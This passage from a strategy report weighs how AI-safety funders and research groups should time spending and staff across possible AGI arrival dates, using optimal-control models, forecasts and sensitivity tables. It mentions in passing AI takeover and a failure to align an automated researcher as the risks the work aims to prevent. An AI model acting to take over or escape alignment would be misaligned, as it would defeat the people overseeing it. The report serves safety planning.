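Influence, I, covers anything from personal connections to laws. The factor c(t) is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook guessed that it was 0.6 in 2022 and would eventually fall to 0.02, as governments and companies compete to shape AI. His other guesses were as follows.

| Input | Research | Influence |
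|---|---|---|
| Returns to spending (η) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the existing stock on new gains (α) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Growth or decay per year (λ) | −0.03 | −0.25 |

On these figures, influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and research loses half in about 23 years. The positive α for influence means that having some influence makes it easier to get more.

The two stocks combine into *preparedness*:

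S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ controls how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At very negative values, the scarcer one limits everything. Cook chose 0.3, because he saw the problem as mainly technical but impossible to solve without influencing developers. Preparedness then takes the place of research in the success curve, and the objective gains a discount:

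Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2% a year, is the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work useless first. Cotton-Barratt had given the same possibility as one reason to do some direct work early.

#### How the solution works

Finding the best schedule is a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a changing system. The method gives each stock a *shadow price*, v, which is the extra chance of success from having one more unit of it at that moment. It then forms the quantity

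H = p × Q × e^(−dt) + v_M × dM/dt + v_R × dR/dt + v_I × dI/dt

The best schedule has to meet these conditions:

- ∂H/∂x = 0 and ∂H/∂y = 0 at every moment. In other words, the last dollar does equally well in research, in influence and in the bank.
- Each shadow price changes at the rate dv/dt = −∂H/∂(stock). A unit of research becomes less valuable as the dates on which it could have helped go by.
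- At the end of the period, the money has run out and further research and influence are worth nothing.

In the simplified version, these conditions lead to a useful rule:

growth rate of spending = (r − h) / (1 − η)

Here h is roughly the hazard rate, if the success curve has about the same slope throughout. Spending should rise over time if the annual return on money is higher than the yearly chance of AGI, and fall if it is lower. In the running example, the hazard rate is 12–15% a year until 2030. If money earns 10% a year, spending should fall by about 3–7% a year. If it earns 20%, spending should rise by 7–11% a year.

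Because the full equations have no exact solution, Cook and Corlouer solved them numerically. Their method doesn't always find the best schedule, so their figures for how much a funder could gain are lower bounds.

#### Results by median and difficulty

The results cover three median dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrives immediately, the chance of success is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The curve is flatter in the harder cases. The first figure in each cell is the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. The second is how much the best schedule improves the result compared with always spending 4%.

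| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 38% | 18%; gain 18% | 15%; gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39% | 12%; gain 15% | 10%; gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12% | 6–8%; gain 6% | 5–9%; gain 2% |

The best spending rates therefore range from about 5% to 35% a year, whereas the community was spending at most 3%. In every case, about half the spending went to research and half to influence.

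A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. This is because a funder far down the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve gains little from each dollar until research and influence have built up. Such a funder saves if there is time, but with a 2030 median there usually isn't. Starting capital matters for the same reason. In the standard case, ten times as much money raises the score from 0.32 to 0.67, and a tenth as much lowers it to 0.09.

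The timing of spending matters most to people with short timelines. A funder who believes the problem is hard and AGI is far off gains little from getting it right, since the best schedule beats spending a flat 4% by less than 2%.

These figures assume the funder knows the difficulty and every other input. A month later, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random and searches for a schedule that does well on average. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few random draws, but for a funder who is unsure about the inputs, these rates seem a better guide than the 30% or 35% in the table.

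#### People instead of money

Cook and Corlouer built a second model that is closer to our group's choice. In it, the community has a stock of resources, such as people, skills and trust, that grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. The community can use up some of this stock on direct work, which helps immediately but loses half its value in about 1.4 years.

The community should use up 5–10% of its stock of resources each year if the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2030, but at most about 3% if the median is 2040 or 2050. Direct work peaks after the most likely arrival date because the stock is still growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling.

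The model's arrival curve partly explains why this result seems to strongly support building the field first. The curve is log-normal and starts at zero, so AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. According to the paper, a curve with more early probability would call for more direct work at the start. Our group gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in the first year, so we shouldn't take the 5–10% literally.

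#### Betting on the less likely window

The model's results rarely support betting on long timelines when AGI is expected soon, though people with short timelines sometimes argue for this on the grounds that nobody can do much if AGI comes soon. With a 2030 median, saving for later is the best strategy in the model only if the chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes are unlikely to happen first, and influence either stays fairly cheap or matters little. In the example given, the chance of success if AGI came at once was 0.1%.

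The opposite bet, spending early despite long timelines, is easier to justify. Even with a median AGI date of 2050, spending fast is optimal in the model if research can't replace influence and influence either decays quickly or is becoming expensive. A group that expects AGI in the 2040s could therefore have good reason to talk to AI companies and governments in 2027, while they will listen. This depends on the type of work and doesn't justify moving everything to the short window.

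#### Advance warning

The model has an optional "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and can quickly spend some of its remaining money. A six-month warning in which the funder can spend 10% of its money improves the result by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it can spend 20% improves it by 56%. Surprisingly, a funder that expects a warning also does best by spending faster beforehand.

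These percentages are unreliable. Cook later called this part of the model "subtly problematic", credited the economist Phil Trammell with finding the fault, and said he had not recalculated the results. In the model, the value of spending after the alarm, compared with before, depends on the unit of money. Cook assumed that returns to research spending would be worse after the alarm, and represented this by lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. If the funder spends $500 million and we count in millions, the lower exponent makes spending less productive, as he intended, because 500^0.3 is 6.5 and 500^0.05 is only 1.4. But if we count in billions, 0.5^0.3 is 0.81 and 0.5^0.05 is 0.97, so the lower exponent makes spending more productive. The main results are unaffected because they assume no alarm.

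The basic idea is still plausible. A warning is more valuable the more people can do with it, and they would need a plan ready, as in the model. But a real warning is unlikely to be as clear as an alarm. Lifland and colleagues saw METR's November 2026 report as close to an alarm, while Tadepalli read the same evidence and still didn't expect superintelligence in 2027. A group that waits until everyone agrees will probably have no time left to act.

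#### Limits

The model needs about 40 inputs. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each guess, and sometimes only five. Several of them have very wide ranges. For example, his 90% interval for the decay of research implies a half-life of 3.5 to 69 years.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it mostly leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities and AI companies do a lot of safety research anyway, the funder's timing matters less, particularly with long timelines. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives. That was a reasonable simplification when hardly anyone expected a slowdown, but it leaves out the main benefit of the work Jurkovic recommends.

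The model's estimate of the effective altruism community's capital, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune, the total was $15.3 billion, and growth since 2015 was about 7% a year instead of 21%. In the model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though the rate is still above what the community was spending. Planners could not reasonably have predicted the bankruptcy, but they could have made a contingent plan for what to cut if the largest donor disappeared.

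### Whether to save for the last few years

The question of when to spend came up again in 2026, with much more money at stake. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and they expect AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck that now slows organisations' growth. If money grows tenfold in five years, it earns 58% a year, and the rule from the simplified model would favour waiting at any hazard rate in the running example.

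That rule may underrate saving even further because it assumes that money left over when AGI arrives is worthless. But it also assumes that a dollar has the same effect whenever the funder spends it. Carol N (2026) disputes this in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, arguing that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of the year's funding, while $10 billion later could be a small part of a much larger total. Under the logarithmic returns used earlier, if everyone's money grows tenfold, each dollar has a tenth of the effect, so the donor gains nothing by waiting.

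In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N suggests 30–50%. If the giving is spread evenly from August 2026, and ignoring growth, MacAskill's estimate works out to about 1.5% a year and Carol N's to 9–15%. Carol N's annual range is within the range from the 2022 model, while MacAskill's rate is below it.

They disagree less about spending that builds capacity. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now is often whatever lets people give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because they start organisations that need years to learn what works and earn trust. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from a sequence of real events, which AI labour can't speed up. If so, his case for waiting is much weaker.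 *We need unhobbled donors* goes further, arguing that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. That is plausible if AGI arrives by 2030, but a donor who has spent everything by then has nothing left for the medium and long windows.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder, is increasing its spending quickly without planning only for early AGI. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. One of its teams plans only for AGI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It also expects more donors to arrive and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well, so it is funding the first stage described in the two-stage argument for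 field-building.

### A policy the group could use

Ten of our twelve people could start by testing models while the other two prepare for 2030. If nothing surprising happens and AGI has not arrived, the group finishes its testing at the end of 2029 and moves to long-window work in January 2030. It should write this plan down as its default.

#### Review dates and triggers

A short check every three months and a full review each January seem about right. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by a year or more in the autumn of 2026, and a group that looked only once a year could have learned of the change very late. At the short checks, the group looks only for evidence it has named in advance, and it leaves arguments about the plan itself for the January review.

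A good trigger is something that the group will see in time to act on, that people can't easily reinterpret afterwards, and that is much more likely under some AGI arrival dates than others. For example, Kokotajlo's guesses about coding uplift in his August 2026 forecast imply that AI will make software engineers about 12 times as fast by January 2028. If the actual speedup at that point is less than 4 times, growth has been less than half as fast as he expected, and the group should move probability to later windows.

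| Evidence | What the group does |
|---|---|
| In January 2028, AI speeds up software engineers less than 4 times | Starts moving testers to long-window work two years early |
| An outside assessment finds that AI has at least tripled the pace of AI progress | Drops anything that needs more than a year and turns to short projects it has ready |
| The leading countries agree on a pause of several years, with a way to check it | Moves most people to the six-year agenda |
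| AI agents run the group's tests as well as its staff do | Moves testers to checking the agents and deciding what to test |
| A major funder of medium-window work closes | Recalculates other people's effort and considers filling the gap |

The thresholds are our guesses, and another group might reasonably choose different ones. Setting them before the evidence comes in matters more than their exact values, because a group that waits until 2028 to define slow progress will tend to choose a threshold that lets it continue its current work.

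#### Cheap preparation

Some steps take little effort and make a later switch much faster. The two people who aren't testing can begin the reading and small experiments for long-window work and keep a list of projects that would take three months or less. The group can teach new staff general research skills and ask funders for grants that don't tie the money to one programme.

A preparatory step is worth taking if the effort it requires is less than the effort it would save times the chance of needing it. Suppose a step helps only if there is no AGI by 2030 and the news then favors medium-window work. The chance of that is 0.65 × 0.5, or about a third, so the group should spend up to a third of the effort the step would save. Putting two people on preparation takes more effort, but the default plan uses most of their work even if no trigger occurs.

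Funders can also make it easier for groups to change direction by approving grants quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. If a grant normally takes six months, a group with a good reason to change direction has to wait that long to do so.

#### Switching too often or too late

Suppose that changing direction takes half a year out of a three-year stage, which loses about 1 of the 6 units that a researcher-year is worth in 2030. The group should then switch only if the new direction is better by more than 1 unit. Medium-window work is worth 14m − 8 units more than long-window work, where m is the credence in the medium window. So a team on long-window work should switch when m rises above 64%, and a team on medium-window work should switch when m falls below 50%. Between those thresholds, each team should continue its current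 work, even though a new team would use a threshold of 57%. The gap between the thresholds should be a little wider if the news is likely to keep changing, because the group may lose more time switching back.

Without such a gap, a group could spend most of its time reorganising. The AI Futures Project revised its dates at least four times in the 19 months between April 2025 and November 2026. A team that lost six months to reorganising after each revision would have needed 24 months for that alone, which is longer than the whole period.

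Waiting for certainty also reduces the gain from switching. If m rises to 74%, medium-window work is better by 2.3, and switching immediately gains 1.3 after subtracting what is lost in the move. If the group waits a year to be sure, only two thirds of the benefit is left, and the net gain falls to less than 0.6. When a trigger fires, the group should therefore switch within weeks unless someone can show that the evidence is wrong.

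## The whole calculation under rival forecasts

The credences used so far, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, do not match anyone's actual forecast. People who have thought hard about AGI put anything from about 12% to 75% on the short window, and they also disagree about how valuable work is in each window. The group should redo the comparison with these people's estimates before it commits a dozen people for three years.

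### The dispute over short timelines

Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that governments do too little to hedge against transformative AI arriving soon, when people are least prepared, and that specialists in AI risk may do too little for the case where it comes late. In the July interview, he called the governments' mistake the bigger one. He compared governments to a town below a volcano that might erupt within a year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

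Ord's case for slow work is that it can grow to many times its original size. He and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. Ten years ago, an acquaintance of his hoped to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that a long project can achieve a lot, but they are all successes. Ord doesn't count the organisations and fields started in the same years that failed to grow, so his examples don't show how much to expect from a long project.

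Ord also advises people who take late arrival seriously to compromise less with today's company and government leaders, and to avoid statements that will damage their own credibility if AGI takes a long time. But following this advice can reduce their influence over those leaders, which matters most if AGI arrives in 2028.

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people should plan with a wide distribution of timelines, but he thinks most of them should still focus on short ones. He put the chance that AI research is fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks early scenarios offer more leverage, partly because few people have prepared for them, but also because it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed less, riskier worlds usually give more room to help, and people think more practically about things that are close. He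 also expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the work should go into making the future better, not just into preventing disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AGI comes late. He doesn't currently accept this, but he is very uncertain.

Another commenter accepts broad timelines but denies that specialists hedge well against early AGI. The commenter thinks too many people try to solve alignment and too few try to delay AGI, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed the sooner AGI arrives. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how to solve other problems if timelines are short.

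Tsvi Benson-Tilsen believes the opposite, that people working to reduce existential risk put far too much weight on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. In an earlier essay, he explained how this could happen even if everyone's forecast were correct. Each funder pays for the few projects at the top of its list. A project that would help in thirty years but not in ten never reaches the top, so it gets nothing instead of a modest share. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. The ten groups that all chose the short window without talking to one another made the same mistake.

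Tsvi's early period runs for ten years from that 2025 debate, to 2035, so it covers our short window and most of the medium one. The six-year agenda is long-term work by Ord's standards, but to Tsvi it is largely another plan for early AGI. Tsvi wants more work that would become useful in twenty or fifty years, such as research on making people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment.

### Three sets of credences

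| Forecaster | Milestone | What they published | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within about 3 years, 50% by 2038 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 if nobody slows development | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

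None of these forecasters published credences for our windows, so we interpolated or guessed all nine.

In July, Ord gave the same three-year lower limit as he had earlier in the year. That moves his 10% point to mid-2029 and lowers the probability of the short window from the 0.15 used earlier to about 0.12. The split between his medium and long windows depends on how one draws the curve between 2031 and 2038. Using the earlier figures of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 instead changes no programme's expected value by more than 0.3.

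A straight line between Greenblatt's two points reaches about 38% at the start of 2030, which we rounded up. He gave no figure beyond five years, so our even split of the remaining probability is a guess. The same line gives about 28% by the end of 2028. That agrees with Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which puts the chance of full automation of AI research by then at just under 30%. The post's estimate had been around 15% until shortly before, and the post warns that the estimate is unstable.

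The third row is the least certain because Lifland and colleagues gave a range for a single date, and we made up the rest of the curve. Their views had also changed quickly. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August forecast gave only a 23% chance of reaching this milestone by the end of 2027.

Part of the gap between the rows is due to their dates. Kokotajlo's credences from early 2026 (0.40, 0.36 and 0.24) were close to those we assign to Greenblatt. Ord and Greenblatt both gave their figures before METR's November report, and either may have revised them since.

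### The results

The impacts are the same as before. Testing (A) is worth 10, 4 and 1 in the three windows, the six-year agenda (B) is worth 2, 9 and 5, and field-building (C) is worth 0, 4 and 12.

| Credences | A: testing | B: agenda | C: field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.1 | **6.0** | **7.8** |
| Greenblatt | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Changing only the credences reverses the whole ranking. C is worth two and a half times as much as A under Ord's credences, but A is worth more than four times as much as C under the November forecast. Under Greenblatt's credences, the best programme is only about 15% better than the worst, so anyone who shares them needs his other arguments, about leverage and transfer, to make a strong case for A.

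A was already ahead under the August forecast. In that update, by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead's estimates for the automated coder imply credences of roughly 0.60, 0.23 and 0.17, which give 7.1 for A, 4.1 for B and 3.0 for C. A group that trusted the August forecast therefore had no reason to change its programme when the November one came out.

A group that trusts all three forecasts equally gets 5.6 for A and 4.8 for both B and C. If it considers only Ord and the November forecast, C is ahead only when Ord gets more than 58% of the weight. But the group has to address two differences between the forecasts before mixing them this way.

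#### Different milestones

Greenblatt's milestone, the full automation of AI research, comes before Ord's, which is AI able to take over. If the second arrives a year after the first, the short window gets only the 28% that Greenblatt's line reaches by the end of 2028. If we split the rest evenly between the other two windows, A falls from first place to last with 4.6, while B rises to 5.6 and C to 5.8.

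That extra year applies to work on preventing a later takeover, but not to tests of the first automated researcher, which need to be ready by Greenblatt's own milestone. If progress becomes very fast after automation, the lag may be only a few months, so the choice of milestone matters much less.

#### A deliberate slowdown

The November forecast, unlike Ord's, assumes no substantial slowdown. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 2026) reports a forecasting panel's estimate of the chance that deliberate action of any kind delays TED-AI, the milestone in the November forecast, by a year or more. If every such delay pushed AGI out of the short window, the 0.75 credence in that window would fall to about 0.61. If two thirds of the delayed arrivals fell in the medium window, A would be worth 7.2, B 4.2 and C 2.8.

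That overstates the effect, because a one-year delay moves AGI past the end of 2029 only if it was due in 2029. Oscar suggests that allowing for a slowdown might double the value of work that pays off on medium timelines. His example is someone whose probability that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2028 rises from 20% to 40%. Our boundary is a year later, so the gain in our example is smaller.

The panel also gives a reason to doubt the running credences' assumption that a slowdown is more likely when AGI looks close. The forecasters who thought a government-imposed slowdown was least likely tended to have the shortest timelines. Oscar expects longer timelines to make a slowdown more likely overall, since governments would have time to understand the situation and pass laws. If he is right, the method used earlier moves too much probability out of the short window and too little out of the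 later ones.

Even the November forecast leaves a 25% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the short window. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to that forecast. He warns against plans that need more time than 2027 might allow, but also against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A group that chooses A based on the November numbers therefore still needs its two people preparing for 2030.

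### Changing the inputs

Greenblatt's case is about more than credences, and his other arguments might change the choice even for someone who keeps Ord's credences. C is worth 7.8 on those credences.

If A has twice the short-window impact we assumed, 20 instead of 10, its expected value rises from 3.1 to 4.3. That is still well below C, because the short window has a weight of only 12%. A would need a short-window impact of about 49 to match C.

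Now put the 10 back and assume much better transfer, so that A is worth 8 in the medium window and 6 in the long one:

0.12 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.53 × 6 = 7.2

This comes close to overturning C but doesn't. Transfer matters more than leverage here because 88% of Ord's probability lies outside the short window.

Both changes together raise A to 8.4, which beats C. With the better transfer, a short-window impact of 15 is enough. So Greenblatt could persuade someone to work on short timelines without changing that person's credences, but he would have to be right about both leverage and transfer. A transfer of 8 and 6 seems too generous for testing, because AI may be able to run most safety tests by 2030, which was already a reason to lower testing's medium-window impact to 2. Those transfer values are more plausible for work that leaves behind skilled people or good relations with governments.

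The same exercise works for any input. Change one number at a time and note where the leading programme loses its place.

| Credences | Leader | Short credence where the lead changes | A's short-window impact where it changes (now 10) | C's long-window impact where it changes (now 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | C | 0.40 (now 0.12) | 49 | 8.8 |
| Greenblatt | A | 0.36 (now 0.40) | 8.8 | 14.3 |
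| Lifland and colleagues | A | 0.37 (now 0.75) | 3.5 | 76 |

When we changed the short credence, we kept the medium and long credences in proportion. The thresholds are surprisingly close together, between 0.36 and 0.40, although the three forecasts divide the later years quite differently. So most of the dispute about A comes down to whether the chance of AGI before 2030 is above or below roughly 40%. That is a much easier thing to argue about than three whole distributions. (The threshold would be higher, up to about 0.52, for someone who puts nearly all the remaining probability on the long window.)

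Under Ord's credences, the result is most sensitive to C's long-window impact, which the dispute has largely ignored. If that impact is 8.7 instead of 12, a drop of just over a quarter, B takes the lead. The single figure of 12 covers arrival in 2040, arrival in 2100 and no arrival at all, yet the people the group trains in 2027 will have retired long before 2100.

### What the disagreement is about

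Most of the arguments are about credence, which new evidence can change fastest. Records of past forecasts help a little. Todd found that over an 18-month period, you would have forecast quite well by assuming that whatever AI company leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. But the deeper dispute is about what today's successes show. Tsvi thinks people still lack many of the ideas needed to build a mind that can come up with original concepts, and that success on familiar tasks is poor evidence that such a mind is near. Abram replied that AI needs only the abilities that would speed up AI research, and that researchers can keep trying until they succeed.

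In that 2025 debate, Abram agreed that language models did badly on new problems, and said their proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. By July 2026, AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by linking two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. That counts against the view that these systems can only repeat what people have already written. Ord was impressed, but pointed out that AI had not yet shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent a new branch of mathematics. Two colleagues who disagree about this could each write down what they expect AI to do, or fail to do, in the next year.

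The dispute about leverage is partly about how hopeless an early arrival would be. Greenblatt expects riskier worlds to offer more leverage, while Tsvi wrote that if AGI comes within five years, everyone dies. In the earlier formula, the leverage of work that improves the chance of success, P, is proportional to P × (1 − P). This rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as P falls from 90% to 50%, which fits Greenblatt's view, then drops to about 0.01 when P is 1%, which fits Tsvi's. They may therefore agree about how risk affects leverage and differ only about how likely success is if AGI arrives early.

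This can matter even to someone who is sure that AGI is coming soon. If nothing anyone does helps in the short window, all three programmes are worth 0 there, so under the November credences A is worth 0.7 and B and C are worth about 1.8 each. The most useful evidence would be cases where a safety team found a serious fault in a model shortly before release and the developer fixed it. Many such cases would make it hard to claim that late work is useless.

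Transfer is the easiest of these inputs to study, but nobody seems to have measured it. A group could take safety projects from five years ago that tested the models of the time, and check how many of their methods and tools are still used and how many of their people still work on safety. Transfer might even be negative for some projects. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter disputed Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work does little harm if timelines are long. The commenter argued that Anthropic had used the prospect of early AGI to justify building frontier systems, and so brought AGI closer. Someone replied that AI companies would build these systems with or without such justifications. That may be true, but the justifications could still influence people who are deciding whether to work for the companies or fund them. Under Greenblatt's credences, A loses to B if its long-window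 impact is −1 instead of 1. Testing models is much less likely to do this kind of harm than building them.

Transfer can also help the slower programmes. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda is useful if AGI comes early, because the first AIs capable of doing research could continue it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. We gave B a short-window impact of 2 for unfinished work. The argument makes it plausible to raise this to 3.3, which puts B ahead of A under Greenblatt's credences. Under the November credences, the impact would have to reach 8.5 for B to lead, nearly that of testing the models directly. Groups could test the argument now by comparing what AI agents do with and without a half-finished agenda.

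Some of the disagreement is about kinds of work that the table leaves out. The commenter who wants more effort on delaying AGI isn't arguing for A, and neither are Lifland and colleagues, who think companies are not on track to align an automated researcher and want an industry-wide pause. Suppose a campaign for a pause helps only if AGI would otherwise arrive in the short window. To beat the best of the three programmes, its impact there, including the extra years it wins, would have to be above 11 under the November credences, 14 under Greenblatt's and 65 under Ord's. Whether it could do so depends on how much a few more people can change the chance of a pause, which depends more on politics than on AI. Work on making the future better also needs its own row, since a person could accept all of Greenblatt's credences and still choose it.

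### How to report the result

The impact estimates could easily be off by half, so the group should give its funder that margin of error along with the scores of 5.5 for testing and 5.0 for the agenda.

| Credences | A: testing | B: agenda | C: field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.6–4.7 | 3.0–9.1 | 3.9–11.6 |
| Greenblatt | 2.8–8.3 | 2.5–7.5 | 2.4–7.2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 4.1–12.3 | 1.7–5.0 | 0.9–2.7 |

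These ranges make the ranking look less certain than it is. If the group has overestimated every impact by the same proportion, the true values are all lower but their order is the same. Only errors that favour one programme over another can change the choice. The break-even points show how large those errors would have to be to change it, so the group should always report these points alongside the ranges.

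For this example, the group could write that testing is the best choice for anyone who puts more than about 40% on AGI before 2030 and spreads the remaining probability over later years roughly as these forecasters do. Below about 36%, one of the slower programmes is better. The group should also give the date and milestone of each forecast, say which credences it interpolated, and mention that a one-year difference in the milestone reverses the result under Greenblatt's credences.

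It should also name the input that matters most, because more research on that input would help. With the November credences, no modest change to a single input alters the choice, so the group can start work. With Greenblatt's, small changes to the short credence or to A's impact there would alter it, but the programmes are so close that choosing the wrong one would do little harm. With Ord's, the group should find out what happened to people who trained in similar programmes ten years ago. It would learn more from that about whether 12 is the right figure for C than from another month of reading forecasts.
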